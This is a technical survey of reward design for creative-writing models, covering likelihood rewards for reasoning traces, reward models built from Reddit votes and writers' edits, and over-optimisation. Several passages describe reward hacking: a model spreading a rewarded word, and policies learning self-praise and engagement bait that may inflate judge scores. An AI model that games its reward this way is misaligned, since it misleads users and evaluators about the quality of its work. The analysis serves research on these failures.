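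This agrees with the judges, but the sample is small, and 62% means people preferred the thinking model on 31 of 50 prompts. The 95% confidence interval, about 48% to 74%, includes an even split. If people had no preference between the twins, a result at least this favourable to the thinking model would still occur about 6% of the time. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take roughly 360 prompts.

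Another weakness of the comparison with the 70B model is that the model's answers were often very short, such as a bare list when someone asked for places to visit, and it lost many comparisons because of this. The twins wrote responses of similar length, so length can't explain the difference between them. The test also covers only chat requests, with no equivalent for the creative-writing scores.

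### Two tests for reward hacking

A policy that can plan might also be better at exploiting flaws in its reward. Bhaskar and colleagues first tested this with a deliberate flaw. They repeated the training of the Llama base model and its twin, but added half a standard deviation to the reward whenever the response contained the word "absolutely".

The thinking model began with the word in 1% of its rollouts and its twin in 3%. After 40 updates, the thinking model used it in 15%, while the twin was still at 3%. After 70 updates the figures were 96% and 19%, and after 100 both models used it in about 95% of rollouts. The thinking model learned to use the word perhaps 30 updates sooner, despite starting with fewer examples. One possible reason is that the policy can first choose the word in its trace, before writing the response. But this is a single pair of runs, and once a rare word starts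 to earn reward, its growth is self-reinforcing, so luck in the early updates could shift the timing considerably.

The twin's result is just as worrying in practice, because a developer who checked for the problem a third of the way through the run would have found nothing. The twin looked unaffected for the first 40 updates, but by update 100 the word was almost everywhere.

For the second test, they compared responses to the AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench prompts from before and after reinforcement learning, to look for habits that the ordinary Skywork reward might have encouraged.

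| Change during reinforcement learning | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length (words per response) | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses ending in engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Responses that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Engagement bait here means a closing offer to continue, such as asking whether the user wants more ways of doing something. Self-praise means a line like "Here is a comprehensive response". Both models picked up all four habits. The thinking model added fewer bullet points, but its self-praise increased almost twice as much as the other model's.

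Longer answers and bullet points can be useful, so their growth doesn't prove reward hacking. Self-praise is harder to defend, because calling an answer comprehensive adds nothing to it. It could also have inflated the benchmark results, since length control corrects only for length and a judge may favor self-praise as much as the reward model does. Self-praise increased by about 10 percentage points more in the thinking model, which led by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Self-praise alone could explain that lead only if it turned a certain loss into a certain win in more than half of the extra cases. That is unlikely, but a smaller effect could easily account for a point or two. Removing the self-praise from the responses and judging them again would be an easy way to find out.

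## Rewarding the reasoning trace itself

RLMT scores only the response, so it also reinforces a useless trace that happens to come before a good story. Rewarding the trace itself would give a more direct signal, but traces, like stories, have no correct answer to check against, and novelists rarely publish the reasoning behind a chapter.

Training can use published chapters to reward reasoning traces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can also compute the probability of an existing text. If a trace makes a published chapter more probable, the trace presumably contains something relevant to it, and the increase can serve as the reward. This method doesn't need reader votes or a separate reward model.

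Researchers usually measure the increase with perplexity. For a text y of N tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid \text{context}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid \text{context},\, y_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means a better prediction.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

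*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses this idea to train a model to plan fiction. The policy, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a sketch of the whole novel, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It writes a reasoning trace that ends in a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model then uses the plan to write the chapter.

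During training, the frozen copy doesn't need to write anything. It only computes the perplexity of the real next chapter, with and without the plan:

$$I = \Big[1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(\text{real chapter} \mid \text{story information, plan})}{\text{PPL}(\text{real chapter} \mid \text{story information})}\Big] \times 100$$

Suppose the perplexity is 20 without the plan and 19.7 with it, so the improvement I is 1.5%. This improvement compounds over tokens, making a chapter of 2,500 tokens about 10^16 times more probable. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, so an empty plan gets no reward. It is 0.5 for an improvement from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%.

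The data came from 30 novels published in or after 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Gurung and Lapata used 22 books for training (1,004 chapters), four for validation and four for testing. They trained with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and almost no KL penalty.

They compared the trained planner with three alternatives: the frozen model writing without a plan, the same model writing from its own untrained plan, and a version fine-tuned directly on the real chapters. People who work in creative writing judged 20 pairs of chapters for each comparison, spending about half an hour on each pair. These are their overall preferences:

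| Comparison | Wins for the first | Losses | Ties | Win share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan vs no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 | 76.5% |
| Trained plan vs untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 | 64.7% |
| Untrained plan vs no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Trained plan vs direct fine-tuning | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90.0% |

The second row tests the reward most directly, because both models plan but only one was trained. Its 11 to 6 result is weak evidence, since a split at least this favourable to the trained planner would occur about 17% of the time if readers had no preference. The equivalent figure for the 13 to 4 result against no plan is about 2%, but that comparison combines the benefit of training with the benefit of having any plan. Direct fine-tuning was a weak baseline because 1,004 chapters were too few and the model repeated itself.

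A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained less, and readers preferred its trained plans to no plan in only 9 of 17 decided pairs. Readers always preferred the real chapters to the models' chapters, so Gurung and Lapata stopped collecting that comparison.

### What the reward taught the planner

The reward depends on the final plan, so the reasoning before it has the same problem as a trace in RLMT. One example from before training opens with a list of headings that repeat the same placeholder, then describes the chapter sensibly. It scored an improvement of 1.50%. An example from after training scored 2.58%, enough for the full reward, although its closing summary says seven times that the chapter "ends with a sense of" closure, freedom or satisfaction.

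Training also increased copying in the traces. The share of their three-word sequences that did not appear in the story information fell from 61% to 30%. This suggests that the planner mostly learned to select and repeat material rather than to invent it. Such copying may still be useful, because a prompt of several thousand tokens contains many details that a writer could miss, and a plan can bring the relevant ones together.

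In later work on the same task, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, report that the original reward led to repetitive traces and generic advice, such as the observation that the chapter is interesting. Advice like this can raise the probability of almost any chapter. Their remedy is to subtract the improvement that the plan brings to a randomly chosen chapter from another book:

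$$R = I(\text{real next chapter}) - \gamma \, I(\text{chapter from another book})$$

With γ = 1, a plan that improves the real chapter by 1.5% and an unrelated chapter by 1.2% earns only 0.3. The change roughly tripled the ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans, from 0.046 to 0.136, but raised it only from 0.072 to 0.087 in the traces. In a new round of human comparisons, again with 20 pairs each, evaluators ranked chapters from the trained planner above those from the untrained one.

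### OPERA

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, apply likelihood to the steps inside the trace. Their reward for open-ended tasks has two parts:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{ppl}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{self}}, \qquad R_{\text{self}} = \tanh(n/2)$$

R_ppl ranks the rollouts in a group by how probable each one's trace and response make a reference text. A rollout's score is the share of the other rollouts that it outranks. R_self depends on n, the number of productive reflections. These are steps that contain a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and raise the probability of the reference text. Jiang and colleagues call R_self a self-reflection reward, but the policy does not grade its own output.

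The weights heavily favor those phrases. A rollout that comes last in its group but has a single productive reflection earns 0.32, more than the 0.30 earned by one that beats all its peers but contains no reflection phrase. The reward also ignores the size of an increase in probability, so a trace could lower it a lot in one step, recover a little in the next, and still get credit for the recovery. Jiang and colleagues do this deliberately to stop the policy from exploiting small fluctuations, and the tanh function limits what extra reflections can earn, but neither measure requires the reflection to be a real correction.

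Before reinforcement learning, the policy gets a warm start on 20,000 examples with traces from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning then runs for only 26 updates on 1,165 writing prompts and 509 mathematics problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, all graded by language models. The HelloBench column covers writing to a given style or structure.

| Qwen3-8B | EQ-Bench Creative Writing | WritingBench | HelloBench |
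|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 65.3 | 75.1 | 37.1 |
| Warm start | 71.9 | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| + full OPERA reward | 72.9 | 78.2 | 49.8 |
| + reflection reward only | 68.6 | 77.0 | 46.6 |
| + perplexity reward only | 71.3 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| + rubric-based reward | 71.5 | 76.4 | 45.1 |
| + full method, mathematics prompts only | 69.7 | 77.9 | 42.5 |

Most of the gain in creative writing came from the warm start, as it did with RLMT. Reinforcement learning added one point, less than the reported standard deviation of about two. The HelloBench gain of nearly eight points is also smaller than its standard deviation of about ten. Only the WritingBench gain of 1.6 points is clearly larger than its standard deviation, about 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B also gained most from the warm start, which raised its creative writing score from 37.8 to 63.2. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.1.

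Rewarding reflections alone lowered the creative-writing score below that of the warm start, which fits the worry about empty uses of "wait". The run in the last row trained on mathematics problems, which are rewarded simply for a correct answer, so it used neither the perplexity reward nor the reflection reward. It still scored 77.9 on WritingBench, nearly as high as the full method. Much of the one clear gain may therefore not come from rewarding traces for predicting good writing.

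### Searching for traces instead of training on a reward

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, use perplexity to build training examples, without any reinforcement learning. Their method, REER, starts from a text that is already good and looks for a trace that could have led to it:

1. A language model writes a first trace for a prompt and its known response.
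2. The model proposes more detailed versions of one segment of the trace. It can see the known response but has instructions not to copy from it.
3. The search keeps whichever version, including the original, gives the known response the lowest perplexity.
4. It moves on to other segments until the perplexity is low enough or the search reaches its limit.

The known responses came from sources such as a Reddit forum for short stories, out-of-copyright books and existing datasets. Wang and colleagues produced 20,000 traces this way and discarded repetitive ones. They then added public reasoning data on subjects such as mathematics and code, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the mixture. The resulting model, DeepWriter-8B, scored 70.6 out of 100 on WritingBench's literature and art tasks. GPT-4o scored 77.9, and LongWriter-8B, an earlier open model for long texts, scored 52.1.

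The score was 65.7 with only the first version of each trace and no perplexity search, and 57.7 without the writing examples. The search therefore accounts for about five of the thirteen points. The other eight combine the effect of having a trace with the effect of imitating 20,000 good texts. In this category, leaving phrases such as "Hmm, maybe" out of the traces lowered the score more (to 62.0) than leaving out the search did, but in the other categories it had a smaller effect than leaving out the search.

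A practical advantage of REER over a reward is that the traces are fixed before training, so developers can filter out the bad ones and the policy can't keep adapting to a flaw in the score. But the search can still exploit perplexity. A trace that gives away the plot of the known story will make that story more probable, whether or not it resembles a useful way to come up with a story.

### Does predicting one text help to write others?

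Gurung and Lapata tested this directly by comparing each plan's improvement with readers' choices. The rank correlation was 0.33 over 60 pairs, so the reward only weakly predicts what readers like. Jiang and colleagues found a higher correlation, about 0.58, between their perplexity ranking and GPT-4o's scores, but this measures agreement with another model, which may itself give higher scores to predictable text.

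Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, rewarding each trace with the log-probability of a reference answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On long proofs, the Llama model's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Its perplexity on the reference proofs fell from 3.62 to 3.04, the same as ordinary fine-tuning achieved without a trace. Traces collapsed in the same way on general instructions. Penalties that kept the traces long made the predictions worse.

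This doesn't refute the story-planning result, because the training differed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the model to predict the reference answer directly, so it could improve without a useful trace. Gurung and Lapata kept the chapter-writing model frozen, so the only way to improve was through the plan. Longer training may also help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point to an earlier experiment, about ten times longer, in which a related reward eventually beat fine-tuning. Still, their own experiment shows that a model can get better at predicting long texts without learning to think about them.

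One problem is that most words in a long text hardly depend on the reasoning trace. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) estimate that typically only 2–3% of the tokens in a reference text respond noticeably to the trace. In one example, the model had to revise a paragraph to address a reviewer's comments. Because of a single token, "2", plain likelihood ranked a trace in which the model gave up above one in which it correctly understood the change. Xu and colleagues give more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between traces. They also discard groups of rollouts whose responses fail basic yes-or-no criteria, since a likelihood reward scores some response highest even when every response in the group is bad.

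Unusual writing is a harder case because the reward penalizes a good idea that the author happened not to use. It doesn't penalize a chapter just for being strange, since it measures improvement over that chapter's own starting perplexity. Suppose that in similar stories, 70% of authors let the heir keep the house and 30% have her burn it down. Under Gurung and Lapata's reward, a plan that earns 1 when it matches the real chapter and 0 otherwise will average 0.7 for keeping the house and 0.3 for burning it. A vague plan that improves either chapter by just over 1% earns 0.9 every time. The policy should therefore learn to prefer vague plans, then conventional ones. Subtracting the improvement on an unrelated chapter reduces the reward for vague plans, but it doesn't raise the reward for burning the house. A synopsis that mentions the fire does, but then the planner only has to fill in the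 details.

A separate problem is that a few surprising words can add a lot of noise to the reward, because a token's log-probability changes as much when its probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001 as when it falls from 0.9 to 0.09. Xu and colleagues reduce this noise by treating all probabilities below about 0.05 alike. This is sensible for the formatting quirks they mostly found in that range, but an original metaphor is also likely to contain such improbable tokens, and the reward then ignores any change in their probability below the threshold.

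The limited evidence from readers is more encouraging than this argument. Readers judged chapters from trained plans more creative than those from untrained plans in 12 of 17 decided pairs with the 7-billion-parameter model, and in 5 of 13 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's chapters were about as varied after training as before, by simple counts of distinct words and new phrases.

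## Reward models for prose, trained on readers' votes and editors' changes

A published chapter reflects one author's choices, and readers might have preferred a different chapter. A more direct way to build a reward for prose is to train a reward model on people's judgements of prose. Most reward models learn mainly from judgements of chat replies, where people usually prefer the clearer and more correct answer. That may not teach the models to tell a good story from a dull one.

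### General reward models on creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to requests in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews. An automatic filter removed the roughly 15% that had serious grammatical errors, contradicted facts or ignored the request. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

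Four scalar reward models picked the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen general language models judging the same pairs averaged 53.9%. One of the scalar models was a version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Bhaskar and colleagues used as their reward. It scored 53.1% on the English pairs and 49.0% on English fiction. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning did so little for their models' creative writing after the warm start.

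Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% average with 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before they choose. The 81.8% is the score of the best of three such models, in the language where it did better. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Their developers also trained the three models differently, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning helps.

The control for length did not work very well either. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with medians of 962 and 792. Reward models tend to favour longer text, which should have helped them here, so their low scores are, if anything, stronger evidence against them. The 81.8% is harder to interpret because some of it could come from this bias towards length.

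The paper also stresses how much accuracy varies by genre. One scalar model, built to grade mathematics, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. However, nearly all the accuracies for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably has only 11 pairs, and 18.2% would mean two correct answers. Swings of this size are to be expected when so many models are tested on so few pairs.

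### Votes on Reddit stories

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, trained reward models on votes that readers had already cast. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, someone posts a premise, other users reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Raw vote counts are misleading, because a story posted in the first hour has longer to collect votes than one posted the next day. Longer stories also tend to win. The team therefore built pairs of stories in four steps:

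1. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and no more than 2,048 tokens.
2. They paired stories written for the same prompt and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.
3. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the later one. It won despite having less time, so an early start can't explain its lead.
4. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs. They removed pairs until winners were longer and shorter equally often, across the whole range of length differences.

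This produced 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. Applying the rules seems to have been worth losing the data they excluded. A small model trained without the rule on posting order levelled off at 65% on the test set. Without the length correction, it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story. The same model scored higher when trained on the much smaller filtered set, but this version had some advantage because the test set follows the same rules.

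The best scalar reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, predicted 78% of the test pairs correctly. A generative reward model that answers only "A" or "B" did about as well. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and small open models scored 58% to 60%. These judges are old, and newer ones may have closed the five-point gap.

Training the generative model to write out reasons before judging lowered its accuracy to 72%. This is a cleaner test of reasoning than the one in WritingPreferenceBench, because the team compared versions trained on the same stories. But GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons used in training, and it is a worse judge of these stories than the trained models, so better reasons might have helped.

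Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see which kinds won. Winning stories often had a twist or a joke. In one 50-word story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then pours out the shampoo. Losing stories were often flat or confusing, sometimes because they introduced too many characters. A separate analysis found that a protagonist's private thoughts and witty dialogue predicted a win, while long passages of world-building predicted a loss. A simple model using only such features picked the winner in 61.2% of pairs, so these features explain some of the votes but far from all.

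### New stories and individual readers

The LitBench test set consists of human stories, but a training reward has to score a language model's stories. The team therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the scalar reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 online workers compared each pair, and they chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. In the first version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) gave the split as 57% to 41% and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

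The drop from 78% to 56.4% is partly due to a difference in what the two figures measure. The 78% is how often the reward model picked the story that a crowd had voted up, whereas the 56.4% is how often it matched an individual's choice, and individuals disagree a great deal. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 516 college-educated readers compared short literary passages. Their agreement on quality had a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two readers chose the same passage roughly 54% of the time. At that level of agreement, even a program that always picked the majority's favourite would match no more than about 64% of individual choices.

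Still, 56.4% is a modest result for a comparison between the stories the reward model ranked best and worst out of 64, which should be the easiest to tell apart. The test also used only 40 pairs and a few hundred votes, so the margin of error is at least four or five points either way.

### Professional writers' edits

A vote records which story a reader preferred, but not what was wrong with the other one. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, collected more specific judgements by paying writers to fix AI text. To produce that text, the researchers had GPT-4o turn each of a set of published paragraphs, mostly fiction from The New Yorker, into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote paragraphs from these instructions.

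Eighteen writers, recruited through American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs), edited the resulting paragraphs. They highlighted any phrase that bothered them, rewrote or deleted it, and labelled the fault. They made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, about eight per paragraph. The most common faults were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). One edit changed a sky that "seemed to hover" between dawn and dusk to one that "hovered". The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

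An edit implies a preference because the writer could have left the sentence alone. The two versions share most of their content, so they differ mainly in the fault the writer fixed. In an ordinary comparison, the annotator has to choose between two drafts that may differ in many ways and may both be bad.

To check whether other writers would agree with the edits, the team had 12 of the 18 writers rank three versions of paragraphs they had not worked on: the original, the writer's edit, and a language model's edit. They ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The preference implied by an edit is therefore usually correct, but training assumes it always is.

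### The Writing Quality Reward Model

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same three researchers used the edits to train the Writing Quality Reward Model. They had 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and used 1,000 for training. The best version uses ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They trained it on two tasks at once, picking the edited paragraph out of a pair and predicting the writer's score for a single paragraph.

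To test it, they combined five sets of comparisons into a Writing Quality Benchmark. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right. The fourth column shows the results for a Reddit-trained scorer that Fein and colleagues later built and ran on the same sets.

| Comparison | Pairs | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit votes | OpenAI's o3 | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
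| Published author vs AI imitation | 1,120 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| New Yorker stories and AI versions | 144 | 80.6 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| AI paragraphs before and after editing | 1,206 | 72.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Published author vs student imitation | 300 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| Crowd votes from Chatbot Arena | 1,959 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
| Average of the five sets | | 74.3 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

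Most general models did badly. GPT-4o averaged 40.9%, below chance, mainly because it preferred AI imitations to the published originals. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46.0% and OpenAI's o1 51.7%. The later o3 did clearly better, so this weakness may be shrinking as models improve.

The edit-trained model's 74.3% average depends heavily on recognising AI text. In the first row, the team assumed that the published author wrote better, without having anyone compare the passages. A commercial AI-text detector, which does not measure quality, got all of those pairs right and had a higher overall average than o3. Without the first row, the edit-trained model's average falls to 67.9%.

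The fourth row is probably the most revealing because both texts in each pair are human. The edit-trained model, the Reddit-trained model and o3 score within a point of each other there, though the team again assumed that the published author was better. Training on edits gives an advantage only when a pair includes AI text. That advantage is still useful, since a policy's rollouts are all AI text and the third row shows that the edit-trained model can distinguish a rough AI paragraph from a repaired one.

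A model trained on the edits also doesn't seem to learn much about whole stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often reward models could pick the best of four complete stories. The edit-trained model chose correctly 24.0% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o got 66.3%, and a reward model the team trained on stories got 75.0%. Four language models proposed most of the correct answers, which people then checked, so the test may be biased towards language models' preferences. But the edit-trained model's low score isn't surprising, because it learned from paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, which are long enough for a writer to fix clichés but too short to fix a plot.

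### The test with nine writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu next checked whether the scores could help improve new text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on the writers' edits, then revised each draft 20 times, and the reward model scored the revisions. For each draft, three of nine experienced writers ranked the original, the highest-scoring revision and a random revision without knowing which was which, for a total of 300 rankings.

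The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. When two texts had different scores, the writers preferred the higher-scoring one 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the gap was more than one point. An individual writer agreed with the reward model 55% of the time for gaps of up to half a point and 80% of the time for gaps above three points.

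This is better evidence than the benchmark because people judged the texts, all of which came from language models. The random revision is the most useful comparison because it shows that the reward model's choice added something beyond the editing. The team had already discarded revisions that scored below the draft, so even the "random" revision had passed an initial selection. The benefit of choosing could therefore be somewhat larger than these ranks suggest.

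### Whose taste the scores reflect

LitBench measures popularity on one Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation, and that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged. Pairing stories by posting order corrects for part of the timing effect but not for the other influences. If a well-known user posts later and still gets more votes, that user's story is labelled as better written in LitBench.

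The edit data reflect the taste of far fewer people. The 18 writers were aged 26 to 35, and five of them edited 57% of the paragraphs. They liked plain sentences and disliked explanation. One said many writing teachers had advised against the phrase "seem to". A model trained on these edits might give low scores to a novelist who writes long, ornate sentences on purpose.

A different group of professionals might have made different changes, because experts agree more on which passages are faulty than on what is wrong with them. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same label for the fault. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper version of this pattern among three professional copy-editors who read news articles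 and answers to questions. The passages they marked overlapped by 0.64 to 0.80, but their agreement on whether a whole text was "slop" was about chance (kappas from −0.12 to 0.11).

This supports using edits, since experts seem to agree more about where a text goes wrong than about how good it is overall. But the comparison slightly favors edits because the overlap measure, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for chance. Two editors who each mark half a page at random will still overlap by about half.

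Experts agree with one another about overall quality more than other readers do. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study of literary passages, 28 readers with MFA training had a kappa of 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.08 for general readers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives a similarly moderate figure for humour, 0.40 on a related scale, from seven joke writers who rated 80 texts.

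Older research in psychology found much higher agreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study in which experts agreed extremely well on the creativity of teenagers' stories, poems and essays. Teenagers' work probably varies a lot in quality, which makes it easier to rank than polished passages or several rollouts from one policy. The paper also describes a 1975 experiment in which the publisher Houghton Mifflin rejected a retyped copy of a novel that had won the National Book Award.

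Experts and lay readers can also prefer opposite things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts preferred human passages to those of prompted AI models 82.7% of the time, while lay readers did so only 44.0% of the time. The lay readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise identifies a group of mostly lay readers who value accessible text and a rich vocabulary. A policy trained to please one group may therefore get worse by the other's standards, and averaging their votes wouldn't fix this.

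The experts sometimes preferred AI writing. When Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon fine-tuned ChatGPT on a single author's complete works, MFA-trained readers preferred its passages to those of trained writers, with an estimated win rate of 58%. The AI-text detector flagged only 3% of these passages. A reward model that works mainly by spotting AI mannerisms would have little basis for scoring such text.

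### Why good selection need not mean good training

The LitBench and Writing Quality teams used their reward models to choose among finished texts, not to train a policy. Selection amplifies a reward model's errors much less than training does. Suppose a reward model overrates a word that appears in 1% of revisions. About 18% of batches of 20 contain at least one such revision, so at most about 18% of the selected texts can include the word. Training has no such limit, because each update builds on the one before. This is how "absolutely" spread to almost every response in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment.

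Training can also lead the policy to kinds of text that the reward model has never seen. The Writing Quality Reward Model was trained only on AI paragraphs and their repaired versions, and its developers found that it was not fully able to reward better human writing. Before using it to compare language models with famous authors, they retrained it with 180 human paragraphs, scoring those by award-winning authors 10 and those by published MFA students 7.5. The original data contain few examples of clean but dull prose, so a policy might well earn high scores by writing it.

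Training with GRPO also loses information, because it rescales the scores within each group and so discards the size of the gaps between them. The nine writers' rankings show that a small gap in score means very little and a large one means a lot. A person selecting a draft can ignore the small gaps, but rescaling makes them indistinguishable from large ones.

Some direct evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy at choosing stories is a poor guide to the results of training against it. In Xia and colleagues' test, ArmoRM picked the best of four stories 49.7% of the time and the Skywork model 31.0%. Yet in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison of reward models, training against ArmoRM lowered the thinking Llama's creative-writing score, while training against Skywork raised it. These are single training runs, and a different judge graded the results, so the reversal could be partly luck.

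## What happens when a story reward model is optimised for too long

LitBench's scalar reward model predicts Reddit readers' votes on stories with 78% accuracy. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The reward rose for the whole run, but the stories improved for a while and then got worse, and by the end almost all of them contained the word "galactic". Researchers call it over-optimisation when training continues past the point where increases in reward still improve quality.

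### How a habit spreads

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective weights each response's old probability by exp(r/β), so it can make a rare feature common. Suppose 3% of a model's stories take place in space, and the reward model scores them one point higher than otherwise similar stories. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a space story by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of stories in space |
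|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

Only the ratio of the extra reward to β matters. At a β of 0.01, a habit that earns an extra tenth of a point would also spread to 99.9% of stories. Bhaskar and colleagues used a β of 0.001, at which even a hundredth of a point would be enough. Runs like theirs avoid this mostly because training stops early.

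The reward model may correctly predict that most readers would choose each space story over the alternative. But it scores each story separately, so the score doesn't drop when the previous thousand stories were also set in space.

### Where quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its quality falls. Paying people to grade every stage of training would have cost too much, so the study used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. The study then trained the policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model's scores as the measure of its true quality.

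True quality rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The constant a describes how much quality the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, which is at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = a/(2b) for best-of-n.

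In a reinforcement learning run with a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7, where it has risen by 1.36 standard deviations of the gold score. At a distance of 7.4 the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from. A better reward model, with b = 0.4, would move the peak to 4.5 and raise the gain there to 1.79. The reward that the policy trains on keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell when quality peaks.

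Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors alone would slow the rise in quality but not reverse it. If noise in the scores varies as much as true quality does, about half of each extra point of reward is real, so quality keeps rising at about half the rate of reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that combining many qualities into one number gives very different texts the same score, and the policy then tends towards whichever of them is easiest to produce.

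Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty didn't improve the true quality that a policy reached at a given distance, and worked much like stopping early, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, also over-optimise and follow the same kind of curve.

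Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For an idealised version of the problem, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

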